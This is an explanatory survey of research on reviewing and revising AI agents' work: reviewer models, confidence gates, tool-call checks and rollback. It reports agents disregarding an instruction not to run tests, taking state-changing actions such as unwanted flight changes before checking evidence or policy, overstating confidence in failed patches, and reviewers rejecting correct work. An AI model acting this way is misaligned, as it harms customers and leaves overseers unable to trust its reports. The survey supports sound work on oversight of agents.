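The 2% figure may not hold everywhere, because it comes from two models by the same developer and the false alarms came without reasons. A reviewer that invents a specific fault may do more harm, as the persuasive judges did in the experiments by Ming and colleagues. The agents also faced only one rejection per correct submission, so the figure doesn't cover reviewers that keep rejecting until the code changes.

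### Using another model as the check

The outside check in these experiments used the results of the hidden tests. A developer without such tests might ask another model to review each change. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with the same ten models as reviewers. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model's work and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 implementations and was not told which model had written each one. Reviewers could run the code and write tests, and did so in at least 94% of reviews.

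The ten models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct implementations, while the other seven were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones.

In a chain with 19 correct submissions and one wrong one, a strict reviewer would reject between 8 and 11 of the correct ones, and a lenient reviewer fewer than two. The table extends this to 1,000 submissions, 950 of them correct. The last two columns assume the agent breaks 2% of the correct work it has to revisit and repairs 30% of the mistakes the reviewer catches.

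| Reviewer | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted | False alarms | Mistakes caught | Changes broken | Mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.4% | 40.4% | 555 | 30 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.5% | 54.9% | 394 | 23 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 74 | 12 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 94.8% | 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On these assumptions, the strict reviewers would break slightly more changes than they repaired, and around 95% of their rejections would be false alarms. Agents would go through hundreds of repair rounds for no gain. The lenient reviewers would help a little, but even Claude Opus 5.5, the best at telling correct changes from incorrect ones, would improve only two changes out of 1,000 on net. Most of the 50 mistakes would remain.

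The false-alarm rates may be lower in everyday use. The review set included only requests that the author had failed at least once, so it probably contained more difficult or ambiguous requests than usual. Some of the "wrong" implementations may also have been defensible. Cuadron and Gupta had models examine the 4,787 failures in the first attempts, and the models attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

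Strict reviewers may reject correct code partly because they test for details the request doesn't specify. When four models wrote tests from the request alone, the developers' correct implementation passed only 30–56% of their test suites. In 2023, correct code had also failed tests that the Reflexion agent wrote for itself.

The three GPT models rejected 14–34% of their own correct work, compared with 45–61% of other models'. However, they also accepted 68–82% of their own mistakes, compared with 37–52% of other models'. Using the same model as author and reviewer would therefore raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer mistakes.

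### Security settings lost during repair

A repair can leave a program working but make it less secure. Agyekum and Santos studied this in *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), using infrastructure code, which describes the cloud storage, networks and permissions a company wants to set up. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote this code for 458 scenarios. The program Checkov then tested it against security rules, such as whether stored data is encrypted. The models received the errors and had up to five rounds to fix them.

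In 1,103 of 4,440 repair steps (24.8%), at least one security check that had passed before the step failed after it. Because one step can cause several such failures, there were 2,639 in total. In 967 of these cases (36.6%), the check passed again later in the same run, usually after the next step.

The 24.8% figure probably overstates the damage, because one check can apply to several resources. Suppose a design has two storage buckets and only one is encrypted, so the encryption check passes for one and fails for the other. Agyekum and Santos counted a regression whenever a check appeared among the passes before a step and among the failures after it, so this design would count as a regression even if the repair changed neither bucket.

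The stricter count includes a step only if a check passed for every resource before the step and failed for every resource after it. Only 231 steps (5.2%) met this condition. This count misses steps that broke only some resources, such as one bucket out of two, so the true share lies between 5.2% and 24.8%.

The comparison between models also depended on the definition of a regression. When the models received extracts from security documentation, Mistral Large had a regression in 33–41% of its runs by the broad count, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2–5%. By the strict count, neither had any.

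Most regressions came from large rewrites. In 79% of the steps with a regression, the model added, removed or replaced whole resources, which can drop a security setting from the earlier version. These steps changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in steps without a regression. The size of the edit may not be the only cause, because harder scenarios may have both required larger rewrites and led to more mistakes.

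Repair still improved security on average. The first drafts passed 73.2% of their checks. The pass rate rose to 83.1% after three rounds and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Each round covered a different set of runs, because a run stopped once its code passed everything. Both models are also old, as data collection began in December 2024.

### Regressions by model version

Newer coding models seem to break less existing code. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks in Scorch, a framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. Almost all the tasks were to add a new feature, and each agent had one attempt per task. Agents were instructed not to run the test suite, but nothing enforced this, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran tests in 33 of its 129 successful attempts. The results therefore show how often a submitted patch breaks existing behaviour,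 in some cases after the agent had run tests.

| Model | Patches that broke an existing test | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 45.2% | 22.1% |

A model can solve more tasks without getting better at preserving existing code. GPT-5.4 passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but broke existing tests more often, though with 199 tasks the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 improved on both measures, but in 19 of its 82 failures, every test it had written for the new feature passed and only older behaviour broke.

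Regressions also tended to be less common in later models on BOBA-Bench. The share of attempts with a regression fell from 42.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28.1% for Opus 5 and 22.9% for Opus 5.5. It fell from 42.2% for GPT-5.6 to 35.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but was 37.8% for the slightly newer GPT-6.1. These rates cover 20 requests each, so they are not directly comparable with TensorBench's rates for single changes.

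## Reviewing tool calls and actions that are hard to undo

A tool call is a command that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as `get_weather(location="New York")`. Coding agents can usually undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version of the file, but an agent that books flights, deletes records or sends messages often can't take its actions back.

Before a tool call runs, it is only text, and the agent can rewrite it like any other draft. If the call only looks something up, the agent can also repeat it afterwards with little downside. But once a call has changed something, the agent can revise the result only by taking another action, which may also go wrong.

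Suppose a customer asks for the 9:10 flight to Boston on 14 May, and the agent correctly books it for $180. A reviewer misreads the date and reports that the booking is for the wrong day. To change the date, the agent has to cancel the booking and make a new one. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and the last seat at $180 may be gone. If the agent later notices the reviewer's mistake, it may not be able to get the original booking back.

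If the reviewer had objected before the booking, the agent could have checked the date against the request and resubmitted the same call, losing only a few seconds. If it had obeyed the reviewer, it would still have booked the wrong day. Early review therefore limits the harm from a false alarm only when the agent can reject the objection.

### The few steps that change something

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) measured how much state-changing steps matter on τ-Bench, where agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers. It compared the numbers of state-changing and read-only steps in each run with those in a successful reference run.

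Across three models, each additional mismatch in state-changing steps cut the odds of success by 87–96% on airline tasks and 55–92% on retail tasks. (The paper's introduction swaps these two ranges.) An extra or missing read-only step cut the odds by only 1–19%. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, the estimates imply that one state-changing mismatch would lower a 70% chance of success to about 23%, while one read-only mismatch would lower it to 69%.

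Part of this gap comes from the grading. τ-Bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an unwanted change usually fails the task. But a needless cancellation would also harm a real customer, so the grading still reflects an important kind of error.

Cuadron and colleagues had the agent ask the user for confirmation before each state-changing step, since these made up only 14–18% of all steps. In their example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. An agent without safeguards changes it anyway and charges $100 more. An agent reminded of the policy avoids that mistake but cancels the flight, which the customer didn't want either. When the agent has to ask first, the customer tells it to leave the booking alone.

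Confirmation, reminders and trimming old conversation together improved Qwen3-Thinking's results by 19.7% on airline tasks and 10.8% on retail tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark. These figures don't separate the effect of confirmation from that of the other two safeguards. The users were simulated, and real customers may approve requests without reading them.

### Automatic checks before a command runs

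Some checks don't require a user or a second model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) before they run. The program checks whether the syntax is valid, the named tool exists, and the tool accepts the options in the command.

The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the errors. All the false alarms came from the third check, because the program had failed to extract some real options from the tools' help pages. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0% without missing more errors, but the test contained no errors involving that kind of option.

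Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, which is probably a far higher share than a capable agent would produce. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the program would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag 95 valid ones. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two checks, and treating a suspicious option as a warning. An agent can ignore a mistaken warning and leave a valid command unchanged.

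These checks can't show whether a valid command does what the user wanted. They are most useful against actions that go wrong without producing an error. For example, edits made by line number corrupted 99.1% of files with no error message when the lines had shifted by one since the agent read the file. An agent's own earlier edit can cause that shift. Edits that quote the code they replace failed visibly instead, as long as the software required an unambiguous match.

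### Valid calls rejected for having no results

A language model can also check whether a call suits the request, but it may raise false alarms. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tested this at Apple in *Reinforced Agent*. GPT-4o proposed tool calls, and a second model reviewed each one before it ran. If the reviewer objected, GPT-4o revised the call, up to a fixed number of times.

Ta and colleagues first used the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests single requests. The reviewer often rejected valid calls as incomplete because they came without results, even though the calls had not run yet. This caused needless rounds of review in 23% of cases. After they added an instruction that a response containing only a tool call is complete, the share fell to 8%.

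The developers' instructions caused the problem, as with review prompts that assume there is an error, because the developers didn't explain in the original prompt what a finished draft looks like. An unnecessary round takes time even if the agent resubmits the same call. Review with up to five rounds raised the average response time from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds.

### A gain from one domain out of three

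Ta and colleagues also used τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench that adds telecom support. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Reviewer with a short prompt | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Reviewer with a detailed prompt | 40.7 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
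| Grader that picks one of five candidates, detailed prompt | 46.7 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 |

The average rose by 7.1 points with the short prompt, but the whole gain came from telecom. The losses in the other two domains are too small to mean much. The 1.3-point drop on the 50 airline tasks amounts to two more failures in 150 attempts. The safest conclusion is that review helped a great deal in telecom and made no measurable difference elsewhere. The paper does not explain why telecom was different.

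The detailed prompt included instructions to check policies and preconditions, but it did worse than the short prompt and lowered the retail score by 4.4 points. When the reviewer scored five candidate responses and picked the best, the average gain was smaller than with the short prompt, but scores improved in all three domains.

The reviewer also changed how the agent failed. Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of failures, while excessive talking rose from 10% to 27%. If these shares apply to all the runs, violations fell from about 15% to 7% of attempts and excessive talking rose from 5% to 11%, which offset much of the benefit of catching forbidden actions.

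### What a benefit-to-risk ratio can show

Ta and colleagues report a benefit-to-risk ratio of 3.1 to 1 on BFCL for their best reviewer, o3-mini, based on 36.8% "helpfulness" and 11.7% "harmfulness". The paper gives two different accounts of what these percentages are shares of, and whether the ratio is good depends on which one applies.

The abstract defines helpfulness as the share of the agent's errors that review corrects (the recovery rate) and harmfulness as the share of its correct responses that review spoils (the harm rate). Without a reviewer, the agent got 90.9% of the calls right when a suitable tool existed, so the recovery rate would need to be about 10 times the harm rate for review to break even. With these rates, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points, but the paper reports a rise to 91.8%.

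The paper's section on evaluation metrics defines both figures as shares of all test cases. That can't be right either, because review could not have corrected 36.8% of all cases when only about 9% were wrong. Even on the separate test of recognising when no tool fits, the agent was wrong in only 15% of cases.

The reported accuracies with o3-mini, 91.8% and 91.0% on the two tests, rule out both definitions even if this experiment had a different baseline. Accuracy after review could be at most 88.3% if review spoiled 11.7% of all cases, or if it spoiled 11.7% of the correct responses and fixed 36.8% of the wrong ones.

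Both percentages may cover only the cases in which the reviewer objected, though the paper does not confirm this. If so, the ratio would mean about three recoveries for every harmful flip, which would fit a rise in accuracy.

The ratio is still useful for comparing reviewers if the denominators were the same for each. GPT-4o scored 2.1 to 1 with the first prompt and 2.7 to 1 with a revised one, and o3-mini had both higher helpfulness and lower harmfulness. But the ratio can't show whether review is worthwhile for another agent. The accuracy figures also vary between experiments. In this one, GPT-4o with the revised prompt scored 90.4% at recognising when no tool fits. In another, it scored 84.6%, slightly below the agent's score without a reviewer.

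### Checking the evidence instead of the call

A reviewer may be more useful if it checks what the agent has looked up. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents check the relevant facts before acting. They used ten combinations of model and agent software, with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For instance, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent had to confirm that that particular charge was a duplicate and eligible for a refund.

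On tasks that required a single action, agents acted before they had all the required evidence in 37–67% of the runs in which they acted at all. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly 93–100% of the time, and the tenth 83%. A reviewer that second-guesses well-supported calls would therefore find few errors to fix. If 97% of calls were already right, a reviewer that spoiled more than about 3% of them would lower accuracy even if it fixed every wrong one.

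Lin and colleagues count an action without evidence as a failure even if it turns out to be correct, so these rates overstate how often the agents issued wrong refunds. But when the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, three of the combinations still acted in about half the cases.

### Wrong diagnoses after a failed action

If a mistaken action has already changed something, advice about what to do next does not reverse the change. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the state of the environment before each action. When a reviewer decides that the agent has gone wrong, the system restores an earlier state but keeps written notes on what the agent learned.

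In one ALFWorld household task, the agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The system went back to the point before the agent picked up the spray bottle. Because the agent had notes on the contents of the cabinets it had searched, it went to the countertop, found the soap bottle and finished the task.

Yu and colleagues compared several methods on ALFWorld, simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and the general-assistant tasks of GAIA. The table gives average success rates:

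| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Self-Refine | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| An earlier rollback method | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| Rollback with notes | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

Self-Refine did worse than using no recovery method with all three models, although only slightly with Qwen3.8-27B. Restoring an earlier state was not enough either, as the earlier rollback method lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 15 points. On the science tasks, that method rolled back about three times per task, while the new system did so about once.

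More frequent review did not reliably help. When the new system reviewed DeepSeek-V3's science runs at fixed intervals, it reviewed and rolled back more often but succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% when it adjusted the intervals. With Qwen3.8-27B, the variant with the most reviews scored 70.1%, the same as with no recovery method.

One failed run shows how a wrong diagnosis can persist after the mistake that caused it. The agent was supposed to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand. It could not clean the towel, and when it tried to pick up a cloth, the simulator returned only "Nothing happens." The reviewer blamed the sink and the objects instead of the agent's full hand.

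The first two rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it was still holding the towel, which the system treated as progress worth keeping. The fourth went back to the start, when the agent's hand was empty. But by then the notes included a claim that the agent couldn't pick up the cloth, and the agent immediately took the towel again. Six of the nine rollbacks went to the same point, and the run ended after 100 steps without success. The researchers chose this case for its repeated failures and gave it extra steps, so it doesn't show how common such loops are.

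Models struggle to diagnose errors correctly. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 to review 1,821 recorded runs. The models had to notice that something had gone wrong, find the steps where it happened and explain the cause. They noticed problems about 94% of the time, but got all three parts right in fewer than 30% of runs.

The researchers then tested whether agents avoided a similar mistake later. For mistakes made in a single step, agents avoided a repeat 48.5% of the time when the model's review had been fully correct and 37.3% otherwise. Finding the right steps was not enough, since the avoidance rate was 34.6% when the model had found them and 39.6% when it hadn't.

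The 34.6% group includes the fully correct reviews. Without them, the rate is only about 21% for cases where the model found the right steps but misdiagnosed the cause. This correlation may not be causal, since some mistakes may be both hard to explain and hard to avoid. However, it fits the failed cloth task, where the reviewer examined the failed actions but drew the wrong lesson from them.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 968 conversations involving tools. The models did much worse when they had to find and repair their own errors than when they diagnosed errors in someone else's conversation.

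### Agents that edit their own instructions

When an agent misdiagnoses a failure and rewrites its own instructions or tools to fix it, the mistake can affect every later task. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) measured this harm by showing a small model, Qwen3-4B, one of its failures and asking it to revise its instructions.

The original instructions were sound, and the model answered 143 of 180 questions correctly with them. Revising them fixed 28% of the wrong answers but broke 31% of the right ones, so accuracy fell by 19 points on average. More than half of the broken answers ran too long or no longer followed the required format, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled both. Allowing longer answers and other formats reduced the loss to 9.8 points.

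Edits went much better with a tool-using agent, which answered questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs that called a library of helper functions. In one version, the library contained three deliberately planted bugs. When the model could edit only the relevant part of the agent, its edits made about 5% of the right answers wrong but raised accuracy by 11.2 points.

However, He chose that part using knowledge of the bugs, which a real agent would not have. Choosing the right location was also not enough. The edits fixed 90% of the errors caused by the targeted bug when the model was shown a relevant failure, but only 26% when the failure came from another type of task.

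When the model could rewrite the whole agent, it broke only 0.3% of the right answers and gained 4.4 points. This was safer partly because more than half of the rewrites left the agent unchanged. The two versions of the agent started at 59% and 35% accuracy, so there were many errors to fix. If the same rates held for a more accurate agent, full rewrites would do better than targeted edits above roughly 78% initial accuracy.

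## Using confidence to decide whether to revise

An agent whose drafts are mostly right can lose accuracy by revising all of them but gain accuracy by revising only the doubtful ones. A gate gives each draft a confidence score and sends it for revision only if the score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent keeps a draft that scores 0.93 and revises one that scores 0.55.

The score can come from several signals, which differ in cost:

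| Signal | How a developer gets it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, in the final answer or the whole reply | None, if the model's provider supplies them |
| The model's estimate that it is right | Ask whether the answer is correct and read off the probability of "Yes" | One short step |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number from 0 to 100, or a phrase | One short reply |
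| Agreement among samples | Answer the question several times and count the matches | Several full answers |

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured stated confidence using ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Chen and colleagues asked their confidence questions in a separate copy of the conversation, because a question such as "Is the above answer correct?" might influence the revision.

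Zhang points out that a gate saves computation but an acceptance rule does not. The agent applies a gate before revising and skips the revision if the first answer passes, whereas an acceptance rule needs both answers to choose between them. Using agreement among samples to measure confidence can cancel a gate's saving, since answering a question several times may take more computation than revising the answer once.

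### When a gate pays

Suppose a gate sends a share w of the wrong answers for revision and a share f of the right ones. With initial accuracy a, harm rate h and recovery rate r:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)wr − afh

The change is positive when:

w/f > ah/((1 − a)r)

The gate must therefore fire on wrong answers at a higher rate than on right ones, by a factor that grows with initial accuracy. The factor is about 2.7 for the earlier example's agent, which starts at 95% accuracy with h = 0.05 and r = 0.35. Suppose its gate fires on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 6. Over 2,000 tasks, it sends 60 wrong answers and 190 right ones for revision. The agent fixes 21 and breaks nine or ten, so accuracy rises by about 0.6 points. Revising everything would have lowered accuracy by 3 points.

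This gate helps because only 76% of the answers it selects are right, below the break-even accuracy of 87.5%.

A gate also has to do better than revising everything. For the agent that starts at 70%, the same gate prevents 63 harmful flips but also 84 recoveries, so accuracy rises by about 6 points with the gate and by 7 without it.

These calculations treat r and h as the same for every answer, but they may vary. A question that makes a model unsure may also be one it can't solve on a second attempt. If so, r is lower for the answers the gate selects, and the gate needs a higher ratio than the formula suggests.

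The formula by Zhang that weights each harmful flip by λ relative to a recovery also applies to gates:

utility = P(revised and fixed) − λ × P(revised and broken) − η × average cost of revision

Here η is the penalty for computation. The required ratio is then λ times as large. With λ = 3, it rises from 2.7 to about 8.1, so the gate in the example would no longer be worth using. Zhang's experiments cover only the simplest case, with λ = 1 and η = 0.

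### How good the signal has to be

Each threshold gives one pair of values for w and f. Lowering the threshold makes the gate fire less often on both groups. AUROC summarises the signal's performance across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for a signal no better than chance and 1 for a signal that scores every right answer above every wrong one.

AUROC measures only how well the signal ranks answers. Calibration is how closely confidence scores match actual success rates, so answers scored at 80% should be right 80% of the time. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) measures it by sorting agent runs into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate. A gate can work without good calibration. If a model always overstates its confidence by 20 points, the developer can raise the threshold by 20 points.

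With a very strict threshold, a ranking slightly better than chance could select only answers that are almost certainly wrong, but it would trigger so few revisions that the gain would be almost zero. Chen and colleagues therefore require a gain of at least one percentage point and call the lowest AUROC that can deliver it the "calibration floor". In one of their constructed cases, with 74% initial accuracy, a 28% recovery rate and a 96% harm rate, a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 could gain only 0.26 points.

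Their method assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves. With curves of equal width, the best possible gate for the agent that starts at 95% would do this:

| AUROC | Wrong answers revised | Right answers revised | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16% | 4% | +0.08 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 8% | +0.35 |
| 0.90 | 64% | 7% | +0.77 |
| 0.94 | 74% | 6% | +1.01 |
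| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | +1.75 |

The AUROC floor for this agent is about 0.94. The best signals in Hu's experiments with disagreeing peers fell below that, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89. Even a perfect signal would gain only 1.75 points, because the agent has few errors and revision fixes only about a third of them.

### Weak signals in small models, little to gain in larger ones

Chen and colleagues applied this test to 25 combinations of model and task, counting only questions with readable answers both before and after revision. The smallest models, 0.8B and 2B, failed in all six of their combinations. On ARC science questions, the best signal for the 0.8B model had an AUROC of 0.65, against a floor of 0.84. The 2B model came closest to passing on GSM8K maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.74 against a floor of 0.76. In three combinations, no signal could have reached the floor because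 revision almost never fixed an answer or almost never broke one.

The models with 4 billion parameters or more had a different problem. They seldom changed a readable answer, so a gate could gain little by choosing between the first and revised answers. Chen and colleagues calculated how much a perfect choice would gain over the better of two fixed policies, never revising and always revising. Across the 19 combinations with these models, the gain was at most 3.6 points even at the top of the uncertainty range, and in most combinations that range included zero.

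Only the 9B model on TriviaQA had both a good enough signal (0.77, with a minimum of 0.71 needed) and room to improve (2.6 points). However, Chen and colleagues picked the best of several signals for this analysis. A gate that used a signal chosen in advance gained 0.5 points on new questions, which was not clearly better than a gate that fired at random just as often.

The contrast between small and large models is not uniform, because two of the six small-model combinations also had almost no room for gain, at 0.4 points or less. The result also depends on the revision step. If the review fixed more of the larger models' errors, a gate could produce a larger gain.

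### Coding agents that are confident either way

Stated confidence appears to be a poor signal for coding agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after it had seen the finished patch:

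| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC after | AUROC before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A higher threshold could correct for the overconfidence, but no threshold can reliably separate successes from failures when the AUROC is this close to 0.5. Seeing the patch did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, because the fix depended on an exact name it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible patch, which then failed.

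Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but not for GPT, and these changes could also be due to chance. A drop in confidence during the work was no better a warning of failure. Claude's estimates fell in 97% of runs, whether the run succeeded or failed, so a gate triggered by a drop would have fired almost every time.

The three models are about a year old, and they failed most of these tasks, so there were few correct patches for a gate to protect. Overconfidence also appears on simpler work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how well it would do on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them.

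*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that a signal can get a good AUROC for agents just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. The paper's stricter version of the measure compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A gate can still use difficulty, since drafts for hard tasks are more often wrong. But if the signal detects nothing else, the gate will stop working when all the tasks are about equally hard.

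### Zhang's gates against both baselines

Zhang trained gates for most of the 82 combinations of model and task described earlier. Each gate was a small classifier that read features of the first answer, such as its token probabilities, its length and whether it was in the required format. It learned from questions with known answers which revisions had helped and which had done harm. These results compare each gate with both fixed policies:

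| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

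Gating worked best for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. The revisions it allowed corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.2 points over never revising.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate added only eight right answers out of 1,319, or 0.6 points, over revising every answer. It let through 369 of the 381 recoveries and 24 of the 44 harmful flips. A comparison with the first answers alone would have shown a gain of 26 points and made the gate look just as impressive, but nearly all of that gain came from revision itself.

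For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate missed a 27.6-point gain from revision. Its accuracy was exactly the same as that of the first answers, so it probably never triggered a revision. The features of a first answer can show that the model is unsure without showing whether a revision would help.

The gates beat both fixed policies in 19 of 25 combinations on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Many of the wins were by a fraction of a point. Zhang also had a program choose among the three policies for each model and task. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the policy it chose was less accurate than keeping the first answers.

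The gates may succeed partly by detecting badly formatted answers rather than wrong ones. On BoolQ, a simple threshold on a formatting feature beat both fixed policies in 15 of 23 combinations, while a threshold on a confidence feature did so in 10 of 17. The two sets covered different models, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that revision often repairs formatting.

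Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. For some results, the saved records do not show that the questions used to tune a gate were separate from those used to test it. If they overlapped, the gates would look better than they are. Overlap is less likely to explain the gates' failures, because it would usually have improved their results.

The computation saved also varied by dataset. The policy the program chose cut revision text by a median of 56.5% on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and 2% on Corr2Cause.

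### The "If-or-Else" prompt

The idea of revising only the answers a model is unsure of predates these trained gates. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 100 GSM8K problems ten times. They called the model confident about the 87 problems on which its answers agreed and unconfident about the other 13. They then told it, "There are some problems in your previous answer", and asked it to find and fix them.

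The prompt lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.4% on problems where the model was confident and raised it from 27.7% to 39.2% on those where it was not. Overall accuracy fell from 75.6% to 72.4% when the prompt was applied to every problem, but rose to 77.1% when it was applied only to the unconfident ones. This is a clear early demonstration of using confidence to decide when to revise, although it rests on 13 problems and required ten answers to each question.

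To avoid that problem, Li and colleagues used an "If-or-Else" prompt to tell the model to keep its answer if it was "very confident" and otherwise update it. If the second answer differed from the first, they had the model review both and give the better one. The model writes a second response to every question, so the method saves no computation and is not strictly a gate. The last step works more like an acceptance rule.

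On GSM8K, the If-or-Else prompt raised one GPT-3.5 version's score from 74.9% to 77.1%, and adding the final step raised it to 78.5%. GPT-4's score rose from 92.5% to 93.4% with the prompt and to 93.6% with the final step, but fell to 88.4% with a prompt that told it to find problems. On a task of joining the last letters of words, the If-or-Else prompt alone lowered a later GPT-3.5 version's score from 41.3% to 38.7%. Li and colleagues did not test a neutral request to check the answer, so the If-or-Else prompt may have done better than the fault-finding prompt partly because it doesn't imply an error.

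This is the protocol whose gain Chen and colleagues failed to reproduce. They took the prompts and the rules for reading answers from the code that Li and colleagues had released, and ran them on 400 GSM8K problems:

| Model | First answer | After If-or-Else | After the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (original study) | 74.9% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

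The If-or-Else prompt alone gained 2.2 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the original gain of 3.6 points to the prompt alone, but that figure includes the final step.

OpenAI retired that version of GPT-3.5 in 2024, so no one can repeat the original test. The gain did not carry over to two newer models in the new tests, but that is not evidence that the first report was wrong. Formatting caused part of the drop. The protocol marks the final answer with a pair of hash signs, which the Qwen models also use for headings. On questions where both answers were readable, the net effect was zero for the 4B model and a gain of 0.5 points for the 9B model.

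### Reading confidence along the chain of thought

Averaging a model's confidence can hide how it changed while the model worked. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (2026) describes CoRefine, a system that uses the whole sequence of confidence values. Jin, Tanno and colleagues compared thousands of correct and incorrect chains of thought from two models. The correct ones ended with higher confidence but started with slightly lower confidence, so confidence measured early would favor the incorrect ones.

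CoRefine divides each reasoning chain into 16 parts, averages the token confidence in each part, and passes the 16 averages to a small neural network. The network chooses whether to stop, recheck the reasoning or try a different approach. If the network doesn't choose to stop, the model gets a summary of its earlier attempts and tries again, up to 20 times. The model made about 2.7 attempts per problem on average.

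The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-8B on four mathematics contests, along with majority votes among independent answers:

| Contest | One attempt | CoRefine | Vote of 20 | Vote of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.0% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 85.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 77.4% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 80.0% | 86.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.0% | 81.3% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

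CoRefine matched or nearly matched the vote of 20 on both AIME contests with less than a quarter of the text, and it did much better on HMMT. On BRUMO it scored lower than both votes. The main results don't include a system that revised every answer, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing which answers to revise.

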